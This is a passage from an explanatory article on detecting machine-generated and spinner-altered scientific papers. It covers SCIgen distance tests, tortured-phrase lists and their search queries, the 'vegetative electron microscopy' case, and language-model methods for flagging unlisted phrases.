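| Two human papers | 0.23 to 0.55 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| One of each | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

With the word measure, a threshold of 0.41 would sort all 50 papers correctly, because every SCIgen paper is within 0.38 of the other SCIgen papers and every human paper is at least 0.44 away from them. But 42 human papers are far too few to confirm an error rate of one in 100,000, since the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent even with no mistakes among them.

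The closest pair, at 0.23, is two human-written papers that share an author and a narrow subject. Someone looking for suspiciously similar papers would have picked these two first. SciDetect's rule avoids this mistake by measuring distances only to generated samples. Fahrenberg and colleagues prefer the phrase measure, which puts this pair 0.87 apart and almost separates the three rows of the table. The phrase measure has no obvious advantage for SciDetect's rule, since it shrinks the gap between the first and last rows from 0.06 to 0.03.

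Nguyen and Labbé describe a larger test from 2015, in which Williams and Giles used another measure of similarity to search 43,000 genuine papers and 110 SCIgen papers. The search started from ten SCIgen papers, and the papers it returned were used as starting points for further searches. Precision was 96 per cent and recall 99 per cent, which works out at four or five false positives, or about one genuine paper in 10,000.

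### Why a generator resembles a single author

A grammar has a limited vocabulary and fixes the probability of each word. Two SCIgen papers differ only in the random draws, so their word counts vary around the same averages. Human papers in the same field vary more because their authors have different writing habits and different things to report.

Limited vocabulary is part of the evidence that a text is machine-generated. SCIgen uses an average of 1,539 different words per 10,000 and scigen-physics slightly fewer, 1,433, while human computer science papers use 2,178. These figures are hard to use as a test of one paper, because they are averages over all the 10,000-word stretches in each collection, and the 12 scigen-physics papers average only about 2,800 words each.

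Generated sentences are also shorter than human ones. Labbé and colleagues give these lengths, in words:

| Source | Mean | Standard deviation | Most common length | Half the text is in sentences longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIgen | 13.7 | 8.9 | 12 | 16.7 |
| scigen-physics | 11.6 | 10.1 | 10 | 16.6 |
| Mathgen | 9.0 | 6.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Human computer science papers | 17.3 | 13.4 | 1 | 23.1 |

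People mix short sentences with some very long ones, while the generators mostly stay near their average. The contrast is probably a little weaker than the table suggests, because the most common sentence length in human papers is one word, and many of these "sentences" are presumably headings or scraps of formulas left over from converting PDF files to plain text. Labbé and colleagues also call the generators' sentence lengths nearly bell-shaped, which can't be quite right, because in a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of scigen-physics, one sentence in eight would have fewer than zero words.

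Word frequencies differ too. For a long human text, plotting each word's frequency against its frequency rank on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line, a regularity known as Zipf's law. The plots for the grammars have jumps and flat stretches. Words from the same template occur equally often, which would produce a flat stretch.

### Markov chains

The same method failed on text from a Markov chain. The clustering by Labbé and colleagues grouped the two imitations of Barack Obama with the five real speeches used to train the chain, because a Markov chain keeps the word frequencies of its training text. They also tried measures of shared word sequences, but these did not separate the imitations from the real speeches either.

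Fahrenberg and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. They trained a chain on their 42 human papers, used it to generate 50 papers, and compared these with 50 SCIgen papers and 97 human papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. One clustering method, which merges the groups that add the least internal variation when combined, separated all three kinds. Clustering by average distance gave unclear results.

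But the chain was not trained on the 97 arXiv papers. Its training papers came mostly from one branch of theoretical computer science, whereas the arXiv papers ranged from robotics to network detection. The chain's output may have differed from them because of its subject, as 50 human papers on that subject might have. The Obama test compared the output with its own source, which makes the two harder to tell apart. SciDetect's rule might still detect a Markov chain's output if the samples came from a chain trained on the same text, but anyone can train a new chain on different text.

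### Word networks

Amancio (2015), in *Comparing the topological properties of real and artificially generated scientific manuscripts*, tried to detect SCIgen papers from the way words connect, without relying on which words they are. His program removes common words such as "of" and "the", reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, and builds a network with one point for each different word and a link between any two that stand next to each other. In his example, a sentence from a P. G. Wodehouse novel, the name "Carmyle" occurs twice and is linked to *Bruce*, *think*, *express* and *little*.

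The program then calculates 13 features of the network. One is the average number of links that a word's neighbours have. Another is betweenness, which is how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. Amancio divided each feature by its average in 20 shuffled copies of the paper to reduce the influence of word frequencies, then gave the results to three standard classification programs.

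The experiments used 400 manuscripts. The best of three classifiers was right 89 per cent of the time when the human papers came from *Pattern Recognition Letters*, and 95 per cent of the time when they came from arXiv's computer science section or the *Journal of Informetrics*. The worst was right 83 per cent of the time on *Pattern Recognition Letters*, so the usual summary, "at least 89 per cent", depends on choosing the best classifier for each set of papers.

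That journal is also the most realistic test of the three, since its short computer science papers are most like SCIgen's. Some of the higher accuracy on the other two may come from differences in subject and layout. Amancio says the method does not outperform those based on the words, and suggests combining the two approaches. The method probably wouldn't help much with text from Markov chains, which build sentences from words that were adjacent in real text.

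### Matching sentence structure

Nguyen and Labbé's program compares parse trees and checks one sentence at a time. It is meant for papers written by people that contain a few generated paragraphs. In their main test, the samples were 160 papers, 40 each from SCIgen, scigen-physics, Mathgen and the grant proposal generator. They tested the program on 100 other papers from each generator and 100 papers written by people.

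Grammatical structure alone is not enough, because "The rest of the paper is organized as follows" has exactly the same structure as a sentence in the generated samples, and almost the same words. Before parsing a sentence, the program therefore looks for sample sentences with similar vocabulary, where the shared words make up more than 30% of the distinct words in the two sentences. After finding the best structural match, it averages the score with those of the sentences immediately before and after, and flags the sentence if the average reaches 0.5.

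| Method | Human sentences wrongly flagged | Generated sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Structure alone | 95% | 0.7% |
| Structure, vocabulary and neighbours | 0.8% | 19% |
| Random forest | 5% | 58% |
| Boosting | 50% | 11% |

The full program clearly did better than random forest and boosting, two general machine-learning methods that here worked from word counts. The 95 per cent for structure alone is partly due to the threshold of 0.5, which is too low for single sentences without their neighbours. Doubling the samples to 320 papers helped only slightly. The program then missed 17 per cent of the generated sentences and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human ones.

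At a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent, a human paper of 192 sentences would have one or two false alarms, so a lone flagged sentence is very weak evidence. Several in a row are much stronger evidence. The averaging also makes the program miss a single pasted sentence if the human sentences on either side match nothing. Those sentences score 0, so even a perfect match averages only 1/3, which is below the threshold. Two adjacent pasted sentences that match perfectly would each average 2/3, which is above it.

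Nguyen and Labbé tested sentences from papers that were either wholly generated or wholly human. The program should do worse on mixed papers than it does in the table, because the human-written sentences next to each generated passage lower the scores at its edges.

### Choosing between whole texts and phrases

The choice between a phrase search and a whole-text comparison depends first on access. A phrase search needs only an index that covers the paper, while a whole-text comparison needs the file. Of the two, only the phrase search is practical for finding unknown cases among millions of publications. An editor with an unpublished manuscript can compare the whole text but can't use a phrase search to find it, because no index contains it yet.

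Distance to the nearest sample can miss papers that are only partly generated. Replacing one word in a text of N words changes the sum of differences by at most 2, and so the distance by at most 1/N. Replacing a tenth of the words therefore changes the distance by at most 0.1. A human paper at 0.62 from the nearest SCIgen sample would stay above 0.5 if its author replaced a tenth of it with SCIgen text, and the rule would probably miss it. A phrase search or the sentence-structure program has a much better chance of catching it. The paper could also be compared section by section, and Springer's announcement mentions checking parts of a document, but distances are less reliable for short sections.

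The same limit helps when somebody has edited a fully generated paper. Rewriting any tenth of its words increases its distance from the samples by at most 0.1, whereas a few well-placed changes can remove several fingerprints.

Computing time matters little when checking one paper. Fahrenberg and colleagues' program, which does more work than word counting, took less than a second per pair on an ordinary laptop, so a comparison with 100 samples would take under two minutes. But at one second each, comparing 140 million publications with one sample would take more than four years. Parsing is slower still, so Nguyen and Labbé check the vocabulary first. Their program then has to parse only about 39 of the 192 sentences in an average human-written paper, compared with 80 of the 87 in a SCIgen paper.

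Modified generators are a problem for whole-text comparison as well as for phrase search. New technical vocabulary changes the word counts, and in the clustering by Labbé and colleagues, the scigen-physics papers formed a separate group from SCIgen's. Rewriting the templates increases the distance from the existing samples only as much as it changes the word counts. The remedy is to add samples of the new output, which requires no knowledge of the generator's grammar. One paper that a reader has already recognized as generated can be the first sample.

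## Collecting and searching for tortured phrases

Spun papers have damaged technical terms in common, and investigators collect these from published papers one phrase at a time. A spinner has no sentence templates to look up, and comparing whole texts with samples of its output is of little use because each spun paper starts from a different original.

### How a spinner damages a term

A spinner given the phrase "signal to noise" picks at random among synonyms for "signal" and "noise" and leaves "to" alone, without checking whether the whole phrase is the name of something. Cabanac and colleagues list "flag", "motion", "indicator" and "sign" as substitutes for "signal", and "clamor" and "commotion" for "noise". Counting the original words, that allows 5 × 3 = 15 combinations, of which one is correct. "Ant colony", the name of an optimization method, has at least ten tortured versions, which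 combine "subterranean insect" or "underground creepy crawly" with "state", "province", "area", "region" or "settlement".

Many of the substitutes are synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* gives examples from a 2022 paper on coronary arteries. "Magnetic resonance" became "attractive resonance", which uses the sense of "magnetic" that describes a personality. "Pixel-wise analysis" became "pixel astute investigation", with the suffix "-wise" treated as the adjective "wise". In "diminishing dreariness and mortality", "dreariness" presumably replaced "morbidity".

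When Cabanac and colleagues fed the correct terms to Spinbot to reproduce the tortured ones, its output changed from run to run. "Big data" became "enormous data", "huge data" and "large data", and one of the five versions of the proverb about the road to hell was identical to the original. A spun paper can therefore use the correct term in one paragraph and two different tortured versions in others. Failing to reproduce a phrase in a few attempts is also only weak evidence that it did not come from Spinbot.

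The publisher Sage retracted the coronary paper in October 2025 with a notice that linked tortured phrases to language models. Cabanac objected that he could reproduce the phrases with Spinbot but not with language models, and Sage corrected the notice in January 2026. Retraction Watch adds that ChatGPT came out months after the paper, but this is a weaker argument because other language models were already available.

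A language model can produce similar wording if asked. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, had one replace every word of his abstract with a synonym, and "visualization research" became "visual analytics inquiry". Few people trying to disguise copied text would give that instruction, since an ordinary request for a paraphrase works much better. Tortured phrases are therefore still good evidence, though not proof, that an author used a spinner.

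The other common explanation for tortured phrases is translation into another language and back. A Retraction Watch reader translated the article's headline into German and back, and "tortured phrases" became "convoluted language", a sensible paraphrase that is nothing like "subterranean insect province". But this was only one headline, and the translation software of 2020 may have done worse.

### From one phrase to thousands

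The first tortured phrases turned up by chance. Cabanac and colleagues then used each one to find more:

1. Notice a phrase that makes no sense in its field.
2. Work out the expected phrase from the title, an abbreviation or the surrounding text.
3. Search the literature for the tortured phrase, and for versions of it with other synonyms.
4. Read the papers that the search retrieves, to check that they use the phrase in place of the expected one.
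5. Write down any other tortured phrases in those papers, and search for them in turn.

Three of the papers they describe, all from the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, show how quickly one tortured phrase can lead to five more. Someone who notices "irregular timberland" in the paper on sports injuries can also find "innocent Bayes" there, for "naïve Bayes", a simple classification method. Searching for the variant "arbitrary timberland" leads to the paper on logistics, which also contains "huge information" and "organization association", for "network connection". Searching for "organization association" leads to a paper on landscape planning, which has "information distribution center" for "data warehouse".

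The expected phrase is sometimes easy to work out because the paper keeps the original abbreviation, as when one introduces an "individual computerized collaborator" and then calls it a PDA. In other cases, the expected phrase remains uncertain or unknown. The Problematic Paper Screener's public list gives "rythm pattern (?)" for "cadence design" and only three question marks for the combination of "uproarious" and "tree".

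The procedure can find a new paper only if it shares a phrase with papers already found. A collection that starts with phrases about neural networks will spread through computer science and reach medicine through a paper on a topic such as diagnosing tumours by computer. It may never reach a field whose papers contain none of the known phrases, so somebody who works in that field has to notice the first one. PubPeer users have contributed phrases from the health sciences and other fields. Anyone can propose a phrase through the website's feedback form. The Problematic Paper Screener's administrators also read every new PubPeer comment, and they add the phrases that seem likely to cause few false positives.

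On 25 May 2021, Cabanac and colleagues searched Dimensions for 30 tortured phrases. By that October they had 276, which they used to find 1,694 papers. The public list had reached 6,545 entries by early 2025.

The list's current length is less clear. The public page still showed 6,545 entries in June 2026, which would mean no net growth in more than a year. But a 2025 conference abstract by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, gives the length as more than 7,000, and Retraction Watch reported more than 8,000 terms in February 2026. Most likely, the working list has kept growing and the public page is out of date, though the higher totals might also include entries from the screener's other lists. Publishers who download the public version should probably not assume it is complete.

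### Writing the queries

The simplest entry is a tortured phrase in quotation marks. Many phrases need more than that, because their words also have ordinary uses. These entries from the Problematic Paper Screener's list show the main forms:

| Query | Expected phrase | Papers retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| "huge information" | big data | 7,961 |
| "bosom" AND "breast" | breast | 13,118 |
| "magnetic cell separation" NOT "with MACS" | magnetic-activated cell sorting | 5,902 |
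| "gatherings clustering"~10 | clustering | 5,651 |

A search for "bosom" alone would retrieve novels, sermons and studies of Victorian dress. Requiring "breast" as well keeps papers in which a spinner replaced that word in some places but not others, such as a paper about "bosom peril" with "breast cancer" in its title. The query misses papers in which the spinner replaced every "breast", though the reference list will often still contain the correct word. It also matches works of literary history that use both words intentionally.

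Adding a companion word to a query excludes papers on other subjects, but it doesn't help when the tortured phrase is also a normal term in the subject being searched. The query "malignant growth" AND "cancer" retrieved 19,626 papers. Doctors have long called cancers malignant growths, and a medical paper that uses the phrase will almost certainly use "cancer" too.

The query excludes "with MACS" because MACS is the usual abbreviation for the cell-sorting method in the table, and a paper that describes separation "with MACS" was probably written by someone who knows the method. But NOT removes every document that contains the phrase, so the search misses a spun paper if "with MACS" appears anywhere in it, even in the title of a reference.

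The list also includes "corvus corone", the scientific name of the carrion crow, as a possible substitute for "crow search algorithm", an optimization method, and marks the match with a question mark. The query excludes papers containing "corvus corone module for a secured two way", which looks like part of a title that other papers cite. That leaves 4,621 papers, most of which are very likely about crows.

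The tilde in the last row of the table sets a window of ten words, and a longer window produces more false matches. Clausse and colleagues give the example "128 pieces"~5, which searches for a tortured version of "128 bits". This query would also match an archaeology paper that mentions "128 painted pieces of pottery".

The list also contains typing errors. One entry, "business knowledge" AND business intelligence, lacks quotation marks around the last two words. Dimensions presumably searches for those two words separately, anywhere in the paper, which makes the condition much looser than intended. The entry retrieved 8,991 papers.

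Dimensions also matches variants of a query. According to its search help, singular and plural forms match each other even inside quotation marks, British and American spellings usually do, and capital letters make no difference. One entry for "heart ailments" therefore covers "heart ailment" as well. The disadvantage is that a query can also match a proper name. "Cadence design" matches 10,541 papers, but Cadence Design Systems is a company that makes chip-design software, and engineers name it when they describe their tools.

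Ignoring punctuation causes odder mistakes. The entry "message-just", a tortured form of "text-only", can match any sentence in which a computer sends "a message just before" doing something else. Even a phrase as unusual as "image acknowledgment", for "image recognition", can match by accident when a paper's conclusion ends with the word "image" and the next heading is "Acknowledgment". Some of the 9,768 papers that match this phrase may do so only for that reason.

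### Why one match is not enough

The entry "surface region" AND "surface area" retrieves the most papers, 38,686. Physicists and chemists use "surface region" for the layer of a material near its surface, and surface area is one of the most common measurements in the same research. The required companion word therefore doesn't distinguish their papers from those in which a spinner changed "area" to "region".

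Other entries near the top of the list have similar problems. "Brain organization", listed as a tortured form of "neural network", retrieved 25,353 papers, but it is also a legitimate subject in neuroscience. "In the presence of N2", listed as a distortion of "under nitrogen", retrieved 5,077, but a chemist could naturally use either phrase.

Such phrases are still worth searching for, because a spun paper often contains several of them. The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page lists a paper if it matches at least five tortured phrases, or at least one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor". About 3 per cent of papers with any match qualify.

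Suppose that 100,000 papers match at least one phrase and that checking a paper takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. If the rule keeps 3 per cent, 3,000 papers remain, and checking them would take the same person 500 hours, or under four months.

Besançon reports that in 2025 the screener listed 6,583 papers from IEEE for tortured phrases. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about eight months. If they too were 3 per cent of the papers with any match, nearly 220,000 IEEE papers would have had at least one match.

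Innocent matches cluster by subject, as they do with Mathgen's stock phrases, so a sound paper can reach the threshold of five more easily than chance would suggest. An ordinary paper on catalysts could mention a "surface region", an "activity unit", a "test arrangement", an "atomic composition" and a reaction "in the presence of N2". All five are on the list, two of them with companion words ("surface area" and "molecular structure") that the same paper might well contain. The paper would meet the threshold even if nobody had used a spinner.

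Near-duplicate entries may also weaken the rule. The list has separate entries for "image acknowledgment" and "image acknowledgement", and their counts differ (9,768 and 6,423), so Dimensions does not treat the two spellings as fully interchangeable. A paper that uses both could get two matches for one tortured phrase. Someone checking a paper should therefore look at which phrases matched, not only how many.

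The screener keeps some weak signs on a separate "Suspect" list of 356 entries, where a paper counts as more problematic the more entries it matches. The list includes "enormous information", the pair "fluffy" AND "fuzzy" (from "fuzzy logic"), and plain misspellings such as "reserach", which are evidence of poor proofreading but not of spinner use. The division between the lists is not very consistent, since "huge information" is on the main one.

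### Comparing the screener with a second program

The screener depends on Dimensions for both the text and the matching, so it is hard to tell from its results alone whether a mistake comes from the phrases or the index. Clausse and colleagues wrote a program that searches the text of the articles directly. It uses regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match several strings. For example, "(counterfeit|human-made) consciousness" matches both "counterfeit consciousness" and "human-made consciousness". The program translates the screener's fingerprints into these patterns, including fingerprints that use AND or a word window. It ignores metadata, figures, tables, captions and reference lists.

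They tested it on articles from the publisher Hindawi, which supplies its texts as structured files. They chose the years 2020 to 2022 because the screener had flagged the most Hindawi articles in that period, 3,400. After they removed duplicates and set aside 401 flagged articles that were missing from the files, the two methods together had flagged 3,371 articles in 139 journals. The program flagged 2,455 of them, and 1,948 of those were also on the screener's list. The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

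| Flagged by | Articles |
|---|---|
| Both | 1,948 |
| The screener only | 916 |
| The new program only | 507 |
| Total | 3,371 |

Clausse and colleagues report this as an overlap of 58 per cent (1,948 divided by 3,371) and call the results comparable. But 58 per cent seems low for two methods that looked for the same phrases in the same articles. The new program found about two thirds of what the screener had flagged.

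To find out why, they began reading the articles and reported on the top 200. In 100 of these, both methods found a listed expression. There were 48 false positives, which they traced to faulty queries and to the way Dimensions indexes special characters and figures. The remaining 52 were false negatives. Some came from faulty entries in the fingerprint list, and others from the decision to skip figures, tables and references.

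If the 48 are all screener errors, almost a quarter of these articles were flagged for phrases they did not contain. That figure should not be applied to the whole screener, because the top 200 are not a random sample and Hindawi is only one publisher. A "true positive" here means only that the flagged words were in the article, not that anyone had established misconduct.

Leaving the reference list out of the search avoids flagging honest authors who cite a spun paper by its title, but it can also miss strong evidence. Cabanac and colleagues describe a paper on blockchain finance whose reference list includes the phrase "counterfeit neural organization" in entries that match no real publication, so the phrase was not copied from a genuine title.

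Clausse and colleagues presented the evaluation before it was finished. They report that 3,351 articles remain to be reassessed, but they had read 200 of 3,371, which would leave 3,171, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. They conclude that some fingerprints need redesigning. They also invite publishers to run the program on incoming manuscripts, since doing so does not require a subscription to Dimensions.

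### Unlisted phrases and papers that quote them

A search can't find a phrase that nobody has reported. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) suggests how much this matters in one narrow field, the use of machine learning to predict where programs will have faults. The auditors read 101 papers in full and found two with several tortured phrases, including "novel insects" for "new bugs" and "arranging of deformities" for something like the analysis of defects. They then looked up the 7,375 papers they had sampled from in the Problematic Paper Screener and found nine more.

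Two papers out of 101 allow only a very rough estimate. The auditors calculate that the true share in the field could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent, or about 15 to 520 of the 7,375 papers. Even the low end is more than the eleven they had found. They think the screener's list misses phrases from their field because tortured phrases are hard to anticipate and because Cabanac works on the scientific literature in general.

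The five-phrase rule makes gaps in the list more serious. Suppose a spun paper contains eight different tortured phrases, none of them obvious. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being on the list, the paper has a 99.5 per cent chance of matching at least five. In a field where nobody has collected phrases systematically, the chance for each might be 50 per cent. The paper would still almost certainly match at least one phrase, but its chance of matching at least five would fall to 36 per cent. A threshold that saves readers a great deal of work in computer science could therefore miss most of the spun papers in another field.

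Searches miss some papers because the index lacks their text or has a different version. In the comments on Retraction Watch (2025), readers noticed that a 2020 article from an Iranian journal contained a known nonsense phrase in the abstract on its web page, but not in the abstract of the PDF. A search for that phrase would find the article only if the index held the web version.

Papers about tortured phrases cause the opposite problem, because they quote the phrases and can be flagged by mistake. Besançon's essay, which warns data visualization researchers about fraudulent papers, quotes phrases such as "flag to clamor", "invulnerable framework" (for "immune system") and "herbal language processing" (for "natural language processing"). He expects the screener to flag the essay and a person to clear it afterwards. If "novel insects" were added to the list, the screener would also wrongly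 flag the audit of defect prediction and many entomology papers. A query can't reliably distinguish between quoting a phrase and using it, particularly when the index omits quotation marks.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

The origin of a phrase may be uncertain even when it is plainly nonsense and really is in the paper. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who posts on PubPeer as *Paralabrax clathratus* commented on the words "vegetative electron microscopy" in an article in the Springer Nature journal *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. The expected phrase is "scanning electron microscopy", a standard way of imaging surfaces with a beam of electrons. The chemist told Alexander Magazinov, who found the phrase in several other papers through Google Scholar. By early 2025 nearly two dozen papers were known to contain it, and it had become one of the screener's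 fingerprints.

A spinner is an unlikely source of "vegetative electron microscopy", since no thesaurus gives "vegetative" as a synonym for "scanning". Magazinov suggested a document-scanning error. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" in the left column is directly beside "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page would join them. A language model might then have learned the phrase from the faulty text and repeated it, and other authors might have copied the result.

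Most of the papers had authors from Iran, which the scanning error does not explain. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typing mistake or a misread character would be enough for translation software to produce the phrase. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found it in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Those dates make a language model unlikely as the original source, and mistranslation better explains the early papers.

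Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether language models could have spread the phrase later. They gave several models fragments of the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, released in 2020, did so consistently, as did later models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think GPT-3 probably learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

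This shows that the models had learned the phrase, which fits with the increase in papers containing it during the 2020s. It doesn't show that any particular author got the phrase from a model, since an author could have copied it from an earlier article. The test was also easy because the fragments came from texts that already contained the phrase, and a model asked to describe a new experiment might never write it. GPT-3 could also have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers instead of the badly scanned ones.

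The same three words could come from a misplaced dot, a language model or copying, and only some of these involve dishonesty. Apart from the phrase, the article that the Russian chemist noticed is suspicious because Nicholas Wise, who investigates research fraud at the University of Cambridge, matched it to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale.

Retraction Watch reports that publishers reacted very differently. Springer Nature retracted that article in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases". MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy" and removed some irrelevant citations. Elsevier at first defended the wording of a 2024 paper on cellulose. Its spokesperson said the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper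 used it for cellulose made by bacteria, and Magazinov pointed out that this is not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

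## Finding tortured phrases that no list contains

A list of tortured phrases covers the fields that its contributors know. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) found that only 42 of the 6,545 entries on the Problematic Paper Screener's list came from the humanities and social sciences. One is "electronic democratic framework", used in place of "electronic voting machine".

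Even in a well-covered field, a spinner can produce a synonym that nobody has recorded. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers after a check flagged tortured phrases. One paper had "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably for "smart grids" and "smart homes". A list containing only "savvy homes" would have missed both.

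### Learning from known phrases

An obvious approach is to train a program on the known phrases and hope it learns what they have in common. Lay, Lentschat and Labbé (2022), in *Investigating the detection of Tortured Phrases in Scientific Literature*, tried this with paragraphs that other researchers had put through spinners. They cut the sentences into overlapping sequences of five words and labelled a sequence positive if it contained a complete tortured phrase from the list.

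Lay and colleagues trained a random forest on word counts. It classified 98 per cent of sequences correctly, with a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 91 per cent. But they had split the sequences at random, so the same tortured phrase could appear in both the training and the test data. The program may have just memorized words such as "timberland", which a list could detect equally well.

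They then trained a small language model on some of the phrases and tested it on others. It detected 3 per cent of the sequences that contained the unseen phrases. Its accuracy was still 88 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 89 per cent, because that was the share of sequences without a tortured phrase.

Training and testing on equal numbers of positive and negative sequences raised the recall to 62 per cent and the precision to 75 per cent. The model wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the negative sequences. At that rate, its precision on the original mixture would have been only about 27 per cent.

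### How closely the words are related

Another approach needs no training on tortured phrases. It uses word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words near each other. GloVe, a widely used set, derives them from counts of which words occur near each other in Wikipedia and news articles. The usual measure of how related two words are is the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

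The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "breast" at (3, 1), "cancer" at (2, 2) and "bosom" at (−1, 3). The similarity of "breast" and "cancer" would be 8 / (√10 × √8), or 0.89, and that of "bosom" and "cancer" would be 4 / (√10 × √8), or 0.45. Real vectors have a hundred numbers or more, and the similarities are usually lower.

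The words of an established term often occur together, so they should have a higher similarity score than the words of a tortured phrase. Lay and colleagues tested this on two-word phrases. With GloVe, the median similarity was 0.30 for expected phrases and 0.12 for tortured ones. They excluded phrases that scored zero or less, which probably made the gap look smaller than it is. BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each context, hardly separated the two groups (0.51 and 0.49), probably because two words provide too little context.

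Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, repeated the GloVe test on a much larger collection of 2,763 tortured phrases and their expected phrases. For a three-word phrase, they averaged the similarities of its three pairs of words. The mean similarity was 0.136 for tortured phrases and 0.289 for expected ones, with standard deviations of 0.157 and 0.201.

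These spreads are too wide for the method to be much use on a single phrase. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a threshold of 0.20 would misclassify about a third of the phrases in each group. Using the lowest of the three similarities instead of the average would only reduce the error from 34 to 32 per cent. Two other measures of distance between vectors separated the groups even less.

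The comparison is also easier than the real task, because a scientific paper contains many word pairs that are neither tortured phrases nor established terms, such as "remaining samples" or "northern laboratory". The words in these pairs may be no more closely related than those in a tortured phrase.

### Hiding each word in turn

Martel and colleagues had more success with a method that resembles the gap-filling exercises in a language course. They used SciBERT, a 2019 language model trained on scientific papers:

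1. Hide one word of a sentence.
2. Have the model calculate a probability for every word in its vocabulary that could fill the gap.
3. Look up the probability of the word that the author used, or its rank among the model's predictions.
4. Treat the word as suspect if it is too improbable or ranks too low.
5. Repeat for every other word in the sentence.
6. If any word in a noun phrase is suspect, mark the whole phrase.

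For example, in "a family history of breast ___", the model should give "cancer" a high probability and "peril" almost none. In a paper that contains "breast peril", "peril" would be the suspect word, and step 6 would mark both words of the phrase.

The sentences came from the same spun paragraphs that Lay and colleagues had used. About 2,000 contained a known tortured phrase and about 4,000 an expected one. Because spun text can also contain unlisted tortured phrases, Martel and colleagues checked 100 sentences by hand, using glossaries and scientific papers.

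| What the program judged | Measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | Probability | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Single words | Rank | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Single words | Entropy | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Noun phrases | Probability | 0.614 | 0.873 |
| Noun phrases | Rank | 0.615 | 0.867 |
| Noun phrases | Entropy | 0.589 | 0.873 |

Entropy measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for the gap. It depends only on the surrounding words and would be the same whether the author wrote "cancer" or "peril", which helps explain why it did worst.

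The figures for single words come from text with punctuation. Without it, precision fell to between 0.16 and 0.23. The difference seems to come from the mixture of words in the two tests, although Martel and colleagues suggest that punctuation helps the model. Judging by the precision and recall for the two classes, about 15 per cent of the words were tortured in the test with punctuation, but only about 9 per cent in the test without. The model also wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of the sound words when punctuation was present.

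Some of the improvement from words to noun phrases also comes from how hits are counted. In "width and profundity", presumably from "width and depth", the model flagged only "profundity". That counts as one hit and two misses for single words, but as one hit and no misses for the phrase. Counting by phrase is still reasonable, because someone collecting tortured phrases wants the whole phrase and doesn't care which word was flagged.

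The method missed "convoluted neural system", a tortured form of "convolutional neural network". It hides only one word at a time, and each of the three is fairly plausible next to the other two. A spinner's output can therefore go undetected when its synonyms happen to fit together. The method also wrongly flagged "brain tumor" because it gave "brain" a low probability. Many other words can come before "tumor", and the model may have spread the probability across them.

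### What a precision of 0.61 means for the reader

An expert who reads 1,000 phrases flagged in a test like this one would find about 610 tortured phrases and 390 sound ones. That is a good proportion for someone adding to a list, although many of the 610 would be repeats. At a recall of 0.87, the program would have missed about 90 other tortured phrases.

The return would be much worse in ordinary papers. Martel and colleagues took their sentences from text in which tortured phrases were common. They don't give the share of noun phrases that were tortured, but suppose it was one in four. The 700 or so tortured phrases would then have come with 2,100 sound ones, of which the program wrongly flagged 390, or 19 per cent. If it kept the same recall and the same rate of wrong flags elsewhere, the expert would find:

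| Text searched | Noun phrases that are tortured | Tortured phrases among 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The test | 25% | 610 |
| A spun paper | 10% | 340 |
| A journal in which one paper in ten is spun | 1% | 45 |
| A literature in which one paper in a hundred is spun | 0.1% | 5 |

A different guess about the test would change the last row, but the number would stay below ten for any plausible guess. The method therefore makes most sense for finding more tortured phrases in papers that are already under suspicion, for instance because they contain a listed one. A quick search of the literature would rule out "brain tumor" as a tortured phrase, because thousands of sound papers use it.

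### Newer language models

Work from 2025 keeps the idea of hiding words and varies the details. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, also used SciBERT, but averaged the logarithms of the probabilities over all N words of a phrase:

S = (1/N) Σ log P(wordᵢ given the words around it)

Maiti and colleagues flag a phrase if S is below −8, which with natural logarithms means a typical probability of about 1 in 3,000 per word. Scores for 5,000 correct scientific phrases were most often about −4.5, or 1 in 90, while most of 1,000 tortured phrases scored below −9. A threshold of −5 wrongly flagged rare but correct terms such as "eigenvalue decomposition", and −13 missed too many tortured phrases. They chose −8 as the best compromise but report neither precision nor recall for it.

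They prefer a fixed threshold to one based on the paper's average score, because in a paper that is spun throughout, the average is low and nothing stands out. Averaging over a phrase can also hide a suspect word. If one word scores −15 and its two neighbours each score −2, the average is about −6.3 and the phrase passes. Martel and colleagues' rule would mark the phrase because of that one word.

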